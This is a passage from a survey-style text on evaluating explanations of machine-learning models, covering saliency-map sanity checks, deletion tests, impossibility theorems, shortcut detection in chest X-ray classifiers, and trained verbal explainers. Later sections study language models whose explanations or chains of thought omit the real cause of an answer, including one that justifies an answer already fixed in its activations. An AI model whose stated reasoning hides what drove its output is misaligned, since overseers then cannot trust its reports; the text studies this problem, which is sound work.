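A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its saliency map for an X-ray looks the same as the trained network's, the map can hardly depend on what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map after each step with the original. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

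Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the layers. Its maps look much cleaner than plain gradient maps, but they stayed the same no matter how many layers were random, as did Guided Grad-CAM maps. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps did change, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

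With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers were randomized, although the signs of the scores no longer matched those in the original map. The outline remains because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map keeps some of the image's structure.

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a model. On an X-ray from hospital A, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the heart and the scanner's marker. A saliency map that works like an edge detector would outline the marker even if the network ignored it, so a developer could not take the bright outline as proof of a shortcut.

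In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the result depends on the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and then the right map is the same for both. They built tasks in which they knew what a correct map should highlight. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. Guided Backpropagation maps can therefore depend on the model. However, the evidence consists mostly of example maps, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps by eye.

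Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also found that the test gives an excellent score to a map of random noise, because it counts a large change in the map as a good sign and noise changes completely every time. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps to explain why plain gradient maps score so well.

The other problem is that randomizing the upper layers of a network leaves much of the network intact. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ is the upper layers. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero whether $g$ is trained or random. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a trained network, randomized the rest, and found that lake surfaces and grass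 stayed unimportant in the maps.

No one in this exchange disputes that a map should depend on the model, but passing the test is weak evidence that the map is faithful. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, on images, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights, so the test hardly distinguishes between those methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a vision transformer, a newer design that treats an image as a set of patches. The maps changed a great deal after randomization, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, since maps of random noise would have changed at least as much.

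### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If a saliency map correctly identifies the pixels that matter, deleting them should make the model's predictions worse. Binder and colleagues ran a test of this kind, replacing highlighted patches with blurred ones, and ranked saliency methods very differently from the randomization test. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomization test, clearly outperformed the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

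Deletion has its own problem, because an image with many pixels missing is unlike anything in the network's training data. Hooker and colleagues deleted a random 90 percent of the pixels from photographs in ImageNet, a large dataset for training and comparing image classifiers. The accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. When they trained a new network on images with the same proportion of pixels randomly deleted, it reached 63.53 percent. Most of the drop had therefore occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the first network, not because they had lost information.

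Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks after every deletion. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with a saliency method, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour, and trained five networks from scratch on the result. They did this on three image collections. A good ranking should make accuracy collapse, so lower numbers are better:

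| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet accuracy after deleting the top 90 percent |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (on the gradient) | 11.09% |
| VarGrad (on the gradient) | 10.41% |

Three well-known methods did worse than chance. The two that did well compute the gradient for several noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, brought no such improvement.

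Hooker and colleagues could not explain why the two methods worked, but they noticed that both tended to delete whole objects while the others scattered their deletions. Neighbouring pixels look alike, so a retrained network can use them to make up for scattered missing pixels, but not for a whole missing object. ROAR may therefore favour maps whose high scores lie close together, whatever the original network relied on. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) is consistent with this. On small photographs, Grad-CAM, whose maps highlight soft patches, did very well in ROAR. With integrated gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70 percent of the pixels were gone. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but caught up once the researchers smoothed its maps.

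*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients performed poorly in ROAR. It notes that the method fails to identify the features that contribute most, even though it satisfies completeness. Completeness constrains the sum of the scores, so it does not guarantee that they rank the features correctly.

ROAR has a serious limitation because it tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a map correctly ranks hospital A's marker first. ROAR deletes the marker from every X-ray and trains a new network, which learns to use the lungs instead. Accuracy barely falls, so the map scores poorly even though it was correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can have this effect. They delete different amounts of each image because they expect accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy of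 the information is gone.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the deleted areas themselves reveal the label. Suppose a network has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, ROAR deletes it, and the retrained network infers the answer from the position of the hole. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the shapes of the deleted areas in small photographs of ten classes. It reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network that saw the full images. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), a network that exploits this correlation between the deleted area and the label no longer shows how much information the deletion removed from the image.

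Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the removed pixels are hard for the network to detect. With the old filling, integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad ranked last of four variants when the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the least important were removed first. With the new filling, it ranked first in both tests. Across eight methods, the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Retraining made little difference to the new rankings, so ROAD skips it and needs less than 1 percent of the computing time.

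ROAD is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the best overall ROAD score for its new variant of integrated gradients on three ImageNet classifiers. Current language models are harder to test this way. Rong and colleagues trained over 1,000 networks for their experiments, which is infeasible with large language models, and there is no obvious way to replace a missing word with an average of its neighbours. A developer can still delete words from a prompt and run the model again, but this brings back the problem of inputs unlike anything in the training data.

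### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Medicine seems to allow a simpler check, because a radiologist can outline the disease. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with such outlines and had other radiologists do the same task as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally located the disease best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and did better when the model was more confident.

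These results are a good reason not to use a saliency map to locate disease, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the map is faithful to the model. Comparing a map with radiologists' outlines measures its plausibility. If part of the pneumonia classifier's 0.83 comes from the marker, a faithful map has to highlight the marker, and that counts as an error against every radiologist's outline. A method that always coloured the lower lungs, regardless of the model, would often agree with the radiologists. A poor match may mean that the map misrepresents the model or that the model relies on the wrong part of the image, and the comparison cannot show which.

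Researchers still treat a saliency map's match with the object in a photograph as evidence that the map is faithful to the model. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, for example, compares its maps with the outlines of objects and counts the good match as part of the case for "improved faithfulness". But if a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and match the boat's outline poorly. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, reviewed fifteen surveys of how to evaluate explanations and listed fidelity to the model and user satisfaction as separate criteria. They found no agreed threshold for either, so showing that a new method beats an old one does not establish that it is good enough.

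### What the impossibility theorem says

The tests described so far compare methods on particular networks. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked what anyone could conclude from a saliency map in principle, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024). Their theorem is about two kinds of question, both concerning how the output behaves near the actual input. An applicant may want to know whether raising her income a little would raise her score, and a developer may want to know whether changing the marker's pixels changes the output at all.

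Suppose a bank's model uses only income. It outputs 0.2 at the baseline income of zero and 0.7 at the applicant's income of 40,000. Completeness requires the income score to be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. But the model's output may still be rising at 40,000, may have levelled off at 30,000, or may have peaked at 35,000 and now be falling. The score is 0.5 in all three cases, so the applicant can't use it to decide whether to ask for a raise before she applies again.

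The AND and OR models for fever and cough are a two-feature example of this. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each symptom ½ in both models, although removing the cough changes the output of the AND model but not the OR model. The proof itself uses continuous features, such as income or brightness.

The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the (average) output for the baseline.
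- The method is linear. If a model just adds up separate functions of separate features, each feature's score depends on its own function alone.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. A black image nearly always does.
- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, including those made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

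Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any score, the class contains a model with both. As in the bank example, we can construct it by giving the function the chosen behaviour near the input and adjusting it further away until the total equals the chosen score.

To say what follows for a user, Bilodeau and colleagues treat her conclusion as a medical test. Suppose she raises an alarm when the marker's score is above some threshold. Sensitivity is the probability of an alarm when the model does depend on the marker, and specificity is the probability of no alarm when it does not. Each is the value that she can count on for every model in the class, so the worst case decides. The theorem states that

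$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

for every rule that uses only the scores. A coin toss achieves 0.5 and 0.5, and someone who always raises the alarm achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Neither of them has looked at the map, and no rule based on the map can guarantee more. This is what "no better than random guessing" means here.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, so the theorem covers them. People choose these methods for their mathematical guarantees. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general.

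Requiring a guarantee for every possible model may be too strict, since trained networks may be better behaved than the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues respond to this objection in two ways. First, they prove that for a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, the sign of the score is wrong about the direction of the slope in at least a quarter of cases. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted what happened. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tables of data, but no method did on images. The image result is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because each feature was a single pixel, and people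 using an image classifier, in radiology for example, don't ask about single pixels.

The theorem does not cover every question. Most methods describe a linear model correctly, and the plain gradient reliably measures the effect of a small enough change. Occlusion and the plain gradient are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but they can still be wrong.

The surest way out is to ask the model directly. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, a user can vary that feature and run the model again. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and she wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, then $n$ randomly chosen runs never raise a false alarm and detect the change with probability

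$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92 percent. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark. A developer who already suspects the watermark needs far fewer, because she knows what to paint over.

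### When maps disagree or change

A doctor or a loan officer may well see two maps that contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists and compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods often differed on which features were most important, how those features ranked, and whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. The data scientists had no principled way to settle such conflicts.

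Some of this disagreement is harmless in theory because the methods compute different quantities, but it lets whoever chooses the method choose the explanation. A bank that would rather not mention an applicant's postcode could try several methods and show her an explanation that gives the postcode a low score.

Maps can also change when the input hardly does. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made changes to photographs that were too small for a person to see and did not alter the predicted label, yet the maps then highlighted other parts of the image. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it. The adjusted network processed the shifted images exactly as the original network processed the unshifted ones, but several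 methods gave the two networks different maps.

The second experiment is more damaging to saliency maps because the model's reasoning had not changed. In the first, the gradient may really have been different at the altered image, in which case the changed map accurately reflected a function whose gradient varies sharply. Stability also has a drawback. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and others that methods whose scores change only gradually can give wrong advice near a decision boundary, where the right advice flips.

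Retraining can change a map as well. Suppose two lab values rise and fall together. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across runs and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. A ranking that follows each model changes from run to run, and one that stays fixed is wrong about at least one of the models. The remaining option is to leave the two features tied. This problem matters to a scientist who wants to learn which lab value predicts a disease, but a developer who has to explain one finished model can ignore the other runs.

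### Do maps expose shortcuts?

Saliency maps have helped uncover real shortcuts. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that recognized horses in photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, and the maps for those pictures highlighted the tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer labeled the picture as a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labeled that picture as a horse.

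The X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied had a close counterpart to the scanner marker at hospital A. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the images from one hospital system and 1.2 percent of those from another, so a network could do well on the pooled data just by recognizing the hospital, which it could do almost perfectly. Heat maps for a network trained to identify the hospital were strongest in the corners of the image, and on some X-rays they highlighted a metal token that technicians place there. In three of five comparisons, the pneumonia networks did significantly worse on X-rays from a hospital system they had not trained on.

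*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* likewise found that its classifiers did much worse at new hospitals, and that the saliency maps often highlighted the text markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping the markers between images confirmed that they affected the output.

The medical researchers already had reason to suspect a shortcut, because they knew that the hospitals' data were put together differently or had seen accuracy fall elsewhere. In the horse and COVID-19 cases, the maps suggested where to experiment, and an experiment on the model, such as moving a tag or a marker, confirmed that it used a shortcut.

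Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a misleading cue to someone who doesn't already suspect it. They added a cue to training images, so that they knew which networks relied on it. The saliency maps they tested were ineffective at revealing the cue, especially when it was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object. The maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on the cue when it did not. Lapuschkin and colleagues partly address the problem by having a program group similar maps from many images. A group of horse pictures whose maps all highlight the same corner then stands out, even if nobody was looking for a tag there.

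Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, suggest using post-hoc explanations where someone can verify them, as in drug discovery, where a laboratory tests the resulting hypothesis. The developer of the pneumonia classifier can also verify hers. A highlighted corner on a Grad-CAM map could come from the marker or the shoulder, so she can paint over the marker on a hundred X-rays from hospital A and paste it onto a hundred from hospital B. If the classifier's outputs fall for the first set and rise for the second, she has found the shortcut, whether or not the map was faithful. The shortcut would be much harder to find if hospital A's scanner gave every image slightly more contrast instead of printing a marker, because the cue would be spread over the whole X-ray and no part of the map would stand out.

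## How is a model trained to explain predictions in words?

The developer of the pneumonia classifier can compute a saliency map once the classifier is trained, but a verbal explanation requires a model that generates text. In the two-model design that Lipton described, she leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second model to imitate human explanations. Later systems train the two models together or generate the explanation before the prediction. A large language model can both predict and explain without special training, although it also learned from human text.

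### Players who think aloud

Lipton credited the two-model design to Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, but their system learned to play Mario Bros. from people's explanations and did not produce any. His description fits the work of Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, much better. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger and collected 225 moves with explanations. They used these to build a set of rules that generates similar sentences for any position in the game. They then trained a network of the kind used for machine translation to turn the position before a move, the move and the position after it into a sentence.

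On new positions, the network's sentence matched the right rule in 69 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule would have matched in 17 to 20 percent. A match means the sentence suits the situation, not that it gives the reason for the move. Ehsan and colleagues chose the word "rationalization" for this reason, and they state that the text need not represent how the playing agent decides.

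They also asked 53 people to rank three robots that made identical moves. The robot that gave reasons came first, one that only announced its moves came second, and one that showed the numerical value of each possible move came last. An agent of this type chooses the move with the highest value, so people were least satisfied with the robot whose output was closest to the real decision process.

For *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), 60 people played Frogger and gave more than 2,000 explanations, speaking during a ten-second pause after each move. The researchers trained one explainer on a 7-by-7-square window around the frog and another on the whole board. A game-playing agent needs only a limited window, so the second explainer can mention a distant log that the agent had no information about. Yet 48 people had more confidence in an agent with whole-board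 explanations, while 15 preferred one with explanations based on the smaller window. The moves they watched came from human players, so the study could measure how convincing the explanations were but not whether they were true of any agent.

### What the training objective rewards

These explainers, like most of those that followed, learn by predicting a human explanation word by word. If the human text consists of the words $w_1, \dots, w_T$, training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

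$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the prediction to be explained, and $p$ is the probability that the explainer gives to the next word of the human text. Suppose a radiologist wrote "the lower right lung shows consolidation". If the explainer gives "consolidation" a probability of 0.6 at that point, the loss for that word is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. If it moves half of that probability to "marker", the loss rises to about 1.20. Training therefore makes the explainer less likely to write "marker", even if the marker is the reason the classifier's output was so high.

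The formula contains the prediction but not the calculation that led to it. Two classifiers could give the same labels to the same X-rays even though one responds to the marker and the other only to the lungs. An explainer that receives just the image and the label gets identical training data for both, so it will learn to write the same sentences about them. If it also receives the classifier's activations, its sentences could differ, but training rewards using the activations only where they help predict the radiologist's words. The sentences will be faithful if the classifier happens to rely on the same things as the radiologists, but the objective doesn't test whether it does.

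### A reward for naming the right bird

Training by imitation also tends to produce bland text. "This is a brown bird" resembles many human descriptions but doesn't explain why the bird belongs to one species rather than another. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by rewarding wording specific to the class. It used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, with five human-written sentences per photograph. The writers were describing the birds, not explaining classifications. The system adds a phrase such as "This is a Kentucky warbler because" before the generated text.

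An image classifier with 84 percent accuracy supplies the species and the activation for the photograph, and a second network uses both to write the sentence. During training, this network also produces complete sentences of its own. A third model reads each of them without the photograph and estimates the probability of every species. The probability of the correct species, $C$, is the reward, and training minimizes

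$$L - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[p(C \mid \tilde{w})\big]$$

where $L$ is the imitation loss, $\tilde{w}$ is a generated sentence, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such sentences and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. "This bird has a red eye" earns more than "this bird has wings", because fewer species have red eyes.

The third model could identify the species from 59 percent of the resulting sentences, compared with 22 percent for a system that only described the photograph. Hendricks and colleagues thought this comparison unfair because they had trained their system to do well on it, so they also measured how much the sentences overlapped with human ones and asked two experienced bird watchers to rank the output of five systems on 91 photographs. Their system had the best average rank, 2.78, where 3 is the middle. A system that received only the name of the species, and wrote the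 same sentence for every photograph of it, was a close second at 2.92.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which describes how a network arrives at its output, from justification, which describes how the visible evidence fits the output. They aimed only for justification, and their system did not always achieve it. When they gave it a photograph of a cliff swallow and the label "painted bunting", a colourful species, it described colours that were not in the photograph.

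Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, tried to prevent such errors with a "phrase critic". The system writes 100 candidate sentences, splits them into phrases such as "red beak" and searches for each phrase in the photograph. The critic, which learned from human sentences with swapped colours, sizes or body parts, then scores how well the phrases fit the image. This makes a mention of a red beak more likely to be accurate, but the classifier may still have ignored the beak. A critic for X-rays would give a high score to the sentence about consolidation because the cloudy patch is there.

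### Explaining before or after the label

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected text that people had written specifically as explanations. It started from SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, for which a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if the first sentence says that an adult is holding a stick and the second says that the adult is empty-handed, the label is "contradiction", and a good explanation is that holding a stick requires a hand.

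Camburu and colleagues had crowdworkers write one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. The crowdworkers had to highlight the decisive words and then use at least half of them in the explanation. The researchers sent back formulaic answers, which made up 11 percent of the total, and estimated that just under 10 percent of the final explanations were wrong.

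Camburu and colleagues hoped that it would be harder for a model to get explanations right for the wrong reasons than to get labels right that way. In SNLI, the word "nobody" in the second sentence usually means a contradiction, so a model can often guess the label without the first sentence. Models they trained on the second sentence alone got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations. This is encouraging, but it does not apply to a model that sees the whole input, which can take the label from a shortcut and the explanation from everything else.

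The researchers then compared two orders of predicting and explaining. In predict-then-explain, a classifier chooses the label, and a second network receives the label as the first word of its text and writes the explanation after it. The two train together on a weighted sum of the label error and the imitation loss. In explain-then-predict, one network writes an explanation without receiving a label, and a separate classifier chooses the label from this explanation alone.

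| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict (with attention) | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Training a model to predict first and then explain barely reduced its accuracy, but about two thirds of the explanations were wrong, even though Camburu and colleagues counted only cases where the model predicted the correct label. Explaining first looks better, but the comparison is not fully controlled, because they selected the predict-then-explain system for its accuracy on labels and the two explain-then-predict systems for how well they predicted human explanations.

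The figures for explanations come from checking the first 100 test cases by hand. BLEU, an automatic score that measures overlap with human wording, was useless here because the mostly wrong explanations scored 22.40, nearly the same as the 22.51 for human explanations compared with one another. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that later papers also compared only 50 to 100 explanations by hand, because wording varies so much.

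Explain-then-predict guarantees that the text determines the label, because the classifier receives nothing else. However, a classifier can identify the label from human explanations alone 96.83 percent of the time, and it may rely on phrases such as "does not imply" rather than the argument. The method also does not explain why the first network wrote the text. If the pneumonia system worked this way, its first network could respond to the marker by writing "consolidation", and the second could then output "pneumonia" from that word. The explanation would cause the label but hide the system's reliance on the marker.

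### Explanations from radiology reports

Paying radiologists to write thousands of explanations is expensive, but they already write some in their reports. In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) started with 227,827 chest X-ray reports and built MIMIC-NLE, a dataset of 38,003 image-explanation pairs. According to *WeNLEX* (2026), it is still the only known dataset of explanations for chest X-ray classification.

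A program called CheXbert marked which of 14 findings each sentence mentioned. The researchers looked for phrases such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for", and wrote twelve rules about which finding can be evidence for which diagnosis. Consolidation, for example, counts as evidence for pneumonia. One of the researchers checked 100 of the extracted explanations and judged 92 correct.

The model first rates ten conditions as negative, uncertain or positive. For each diagnosis it has rated uncertain or positive, an explainer $E$ then writes a sentence:

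$$e_j = E(h, y, p_j)$$

Here $h$ is the image's activation in the classifier, $y$ contains all ten ratings and $p_j$ is the name of the condition to explain. In training, the explainer gets the true ratings instead of the predicted ones. Training also uses the explainer's errors to adjust the classifier's weights, which is why Kayser and colleagues call the model self-explaining and not post-hoc. They argue that this makes the classifier learn the right reasoning. It does make the activations carry information about opacities and consolidation, but the ratings can still depend on something else in the same activations. The explainer also still writes the sentence as a separate output, after the rating is fixed.

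Kayser and colleagues tried three explainers. A clinician rated their sentences, mixed with those of the original radiologists, on 50 X-rays without knowing which was which:

| Source of the explanation | Classifier's AUC | Clinician's rating (1 to 5) | Same evidence as the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | | |
| RATCHET | 66.4 | 2.90 | 74.7% |
| TieNet | 64.6 | 2.60 | 78.0% |
| DPT, based on GPT-2 | 62.5 | 2.66 | 74.9% |
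| Radiologist | | 3.20 | |

AUC is the probability, in percent, that an X-ray with a condition gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 50. None of these classifiers is strong. The radiologists' own sentences scored only slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Some sentences compared the X-ray with an earlier one that the clinician did not have, and sometimes the clinician disagreed with the sentence.

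The last column shows a score that Kayser and colleagues devised to check whether an explanation cites the right findings. TieNet scored highest on it but got the lowest ratings from the clinician, probably because "lung opacity" is the only evidence in 77 percent of the explanations (29,115 of 38,003). If the test cases have a similar mix, a system that always cited an opacity would score about as well as all three explainers. One clinician's ratings aren't enough to judge how good the sentences are either. A later trial tested whether clinicians make better decisions with a model trained on this dataset.

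### Why the text never mentions the marker

If the developer trained an explainer for the pneumonia classifier on such reports, the explainer would almost certainly not mention hospital A's marker, because radiologists don't give a marker as a reason for a diagnosis.

If a radiologist wrote, "The scanner's marker is visible in the corner of the image," the sentence would not reach the training data. Kayser and colleagues removed sentences containing "technique", "position", "view" or the letters "imag" to exclude technical remarks about the scan. Together with similar filters for patient history and recommendations, this removed almost 300,000 sentences. The remaining sentences still had to satisfy the rules, under which only an opacity, consolidation or a lesion counts as evidence for pneumonia. The filters make sense because an explainer receives a single X-ray, so its output should not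 include claims that the patient's condition has worsened since the last one. But together with the rules, they also ensure that no training example attributes pneumonia to a marker.

Some explainers cannot produce rare words because their vocabulary excludes them. Camburu and colleagues, for example, replaced every word that occurred fewer than 15 times with a placeholder.

For the patient with an output of 0.83, the explainer writes about consolidation in the lower right lung. If someone paints over the marker and the output falls to 0.6, the explanation will probably stay the same, because the classifier still predicts pneumonia and the consolidation is still visible.

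The result may be worse when the classifier labels a healthy patient at hospital A as having pneumonia because of the marker. The explainer receives the diagnosis "pneumonia", and every pneumonia diagnosis in its training came with a finding in the lungs, so it is likely to describe an opacity that isn't there. Kayser and colleagues' automatic scores would not reflect this error, because they cover only explanations of correct predictions.

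### Asking a language model for its reasons

Large language models made it possible to get explanations without a dataset like e-SNLI. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) prompted GPT-3, an early large language model, with a few sample explanations and had people compare its explanations with crowdworkers'. On one set of questions, whose human explanations were often ungrammatical, people frequently liked GPT-3's at least as much. On e-SNLI they clearly preferred the human ones, although GPT-3's were competitive in 36.4 percent of cases.

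A language model with no special training in explanation still has the same objective. It learns to continue human text, including radiology reports, textbooks and many arguments in which people give reasons. It can use the word "marker" and write a sensible paragraph about shortcuts in X-ray classifiers, but its training does not reward it for mentioning the marker exactly when its own answer depended on one.

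The wording of the request also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) prompts a model to answer a question from a passage and add one to three sentences on why the answer follows from the passage. A model that guessed the answer from a shortcut and then found a valid argument for it would have fully followed these instructions. The prompt asks for a justification, in Hendricks and colleagues' sense, but a user may well read the result as introspection.

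### Explanation and chain of thought

A language model can also write its reasoning before the answer, which is called chain of thought. The two orders correspond to different calculations. With the input $x$, the answer $y$, an explanation $e$ written afterwards and a chain of thought $t$ written first, the probabilities are

$$p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid x, y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t)$$

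*CRAFT* (2026) uses the second formula to contrast chain of thought with methods such as LIME and SHAP, which explain a prediction that is already fixed. In the first formula, the model writes the answer before the explanation, so the answer depends only on the input, and replacing the explanation with nonsense would not change it. In the second, the answer also depends on the chain of thought, so a different chain can lead to a different answer.

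*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found that writing out the steps before the answer helped models solve mathematical word problems. When the models wrote the steps after the answer, they did about as well as with no steps.

Only an explanation written after the answer is strictly post-hoc, because a chain of thought is part of the process that produces the prediction. If a user asks the model why it gave an answer, the reply is post-hoc, even if the model wrote a long chain of thought before giving that answer.

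A chain of thought can be unfaithful even though it comes before the answer. In Camburu and colleagues' explain-then-predict system, the label classifier receives only the explanation, but a language model still has the whole input when it writes its answer and can ignore its reasoning. The answer may also be determined before the reasoning begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained linear classifiers on language models' activations at the last token before the chain of thought. On most tasks, these classifiers predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shifting the activations in the direction the classifiers had found often changed the answer, so the early activations can influence the answer as well as predict it. In such cases, the chain of thought may justify an answer that was already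 determined, much as an explanation written afterward does, and separate tests of faithfulness are needed to find out whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

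## Do verbal explanations give the model's real reasons?

People often explain a choice with reasons that had nothing to do with it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which passers-by in a shop picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

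Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what caused their behaviour, so they name a cause that seems likely. In several experiments, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation named much the same causes as the participants. The participants' reports were therefore not evidence of special insight into their own minds.

Researchers test language models' explanations in a similar way. They add a possible cause to the input, check that it changes the output, and look for it in the explanation. The developer of the pneumonia classifier could paste hospital A's marker onto X-rays from hospital B. Whenever the diagnosis changes, a faithful explanation should mention the marker.

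### A word that changes the answer

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues looked for words that change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. They used T5, an early language model they had trained on e-SNLI and two sets of common-sense questions with human explanations.

In one example from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", which is right because the suit is black, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

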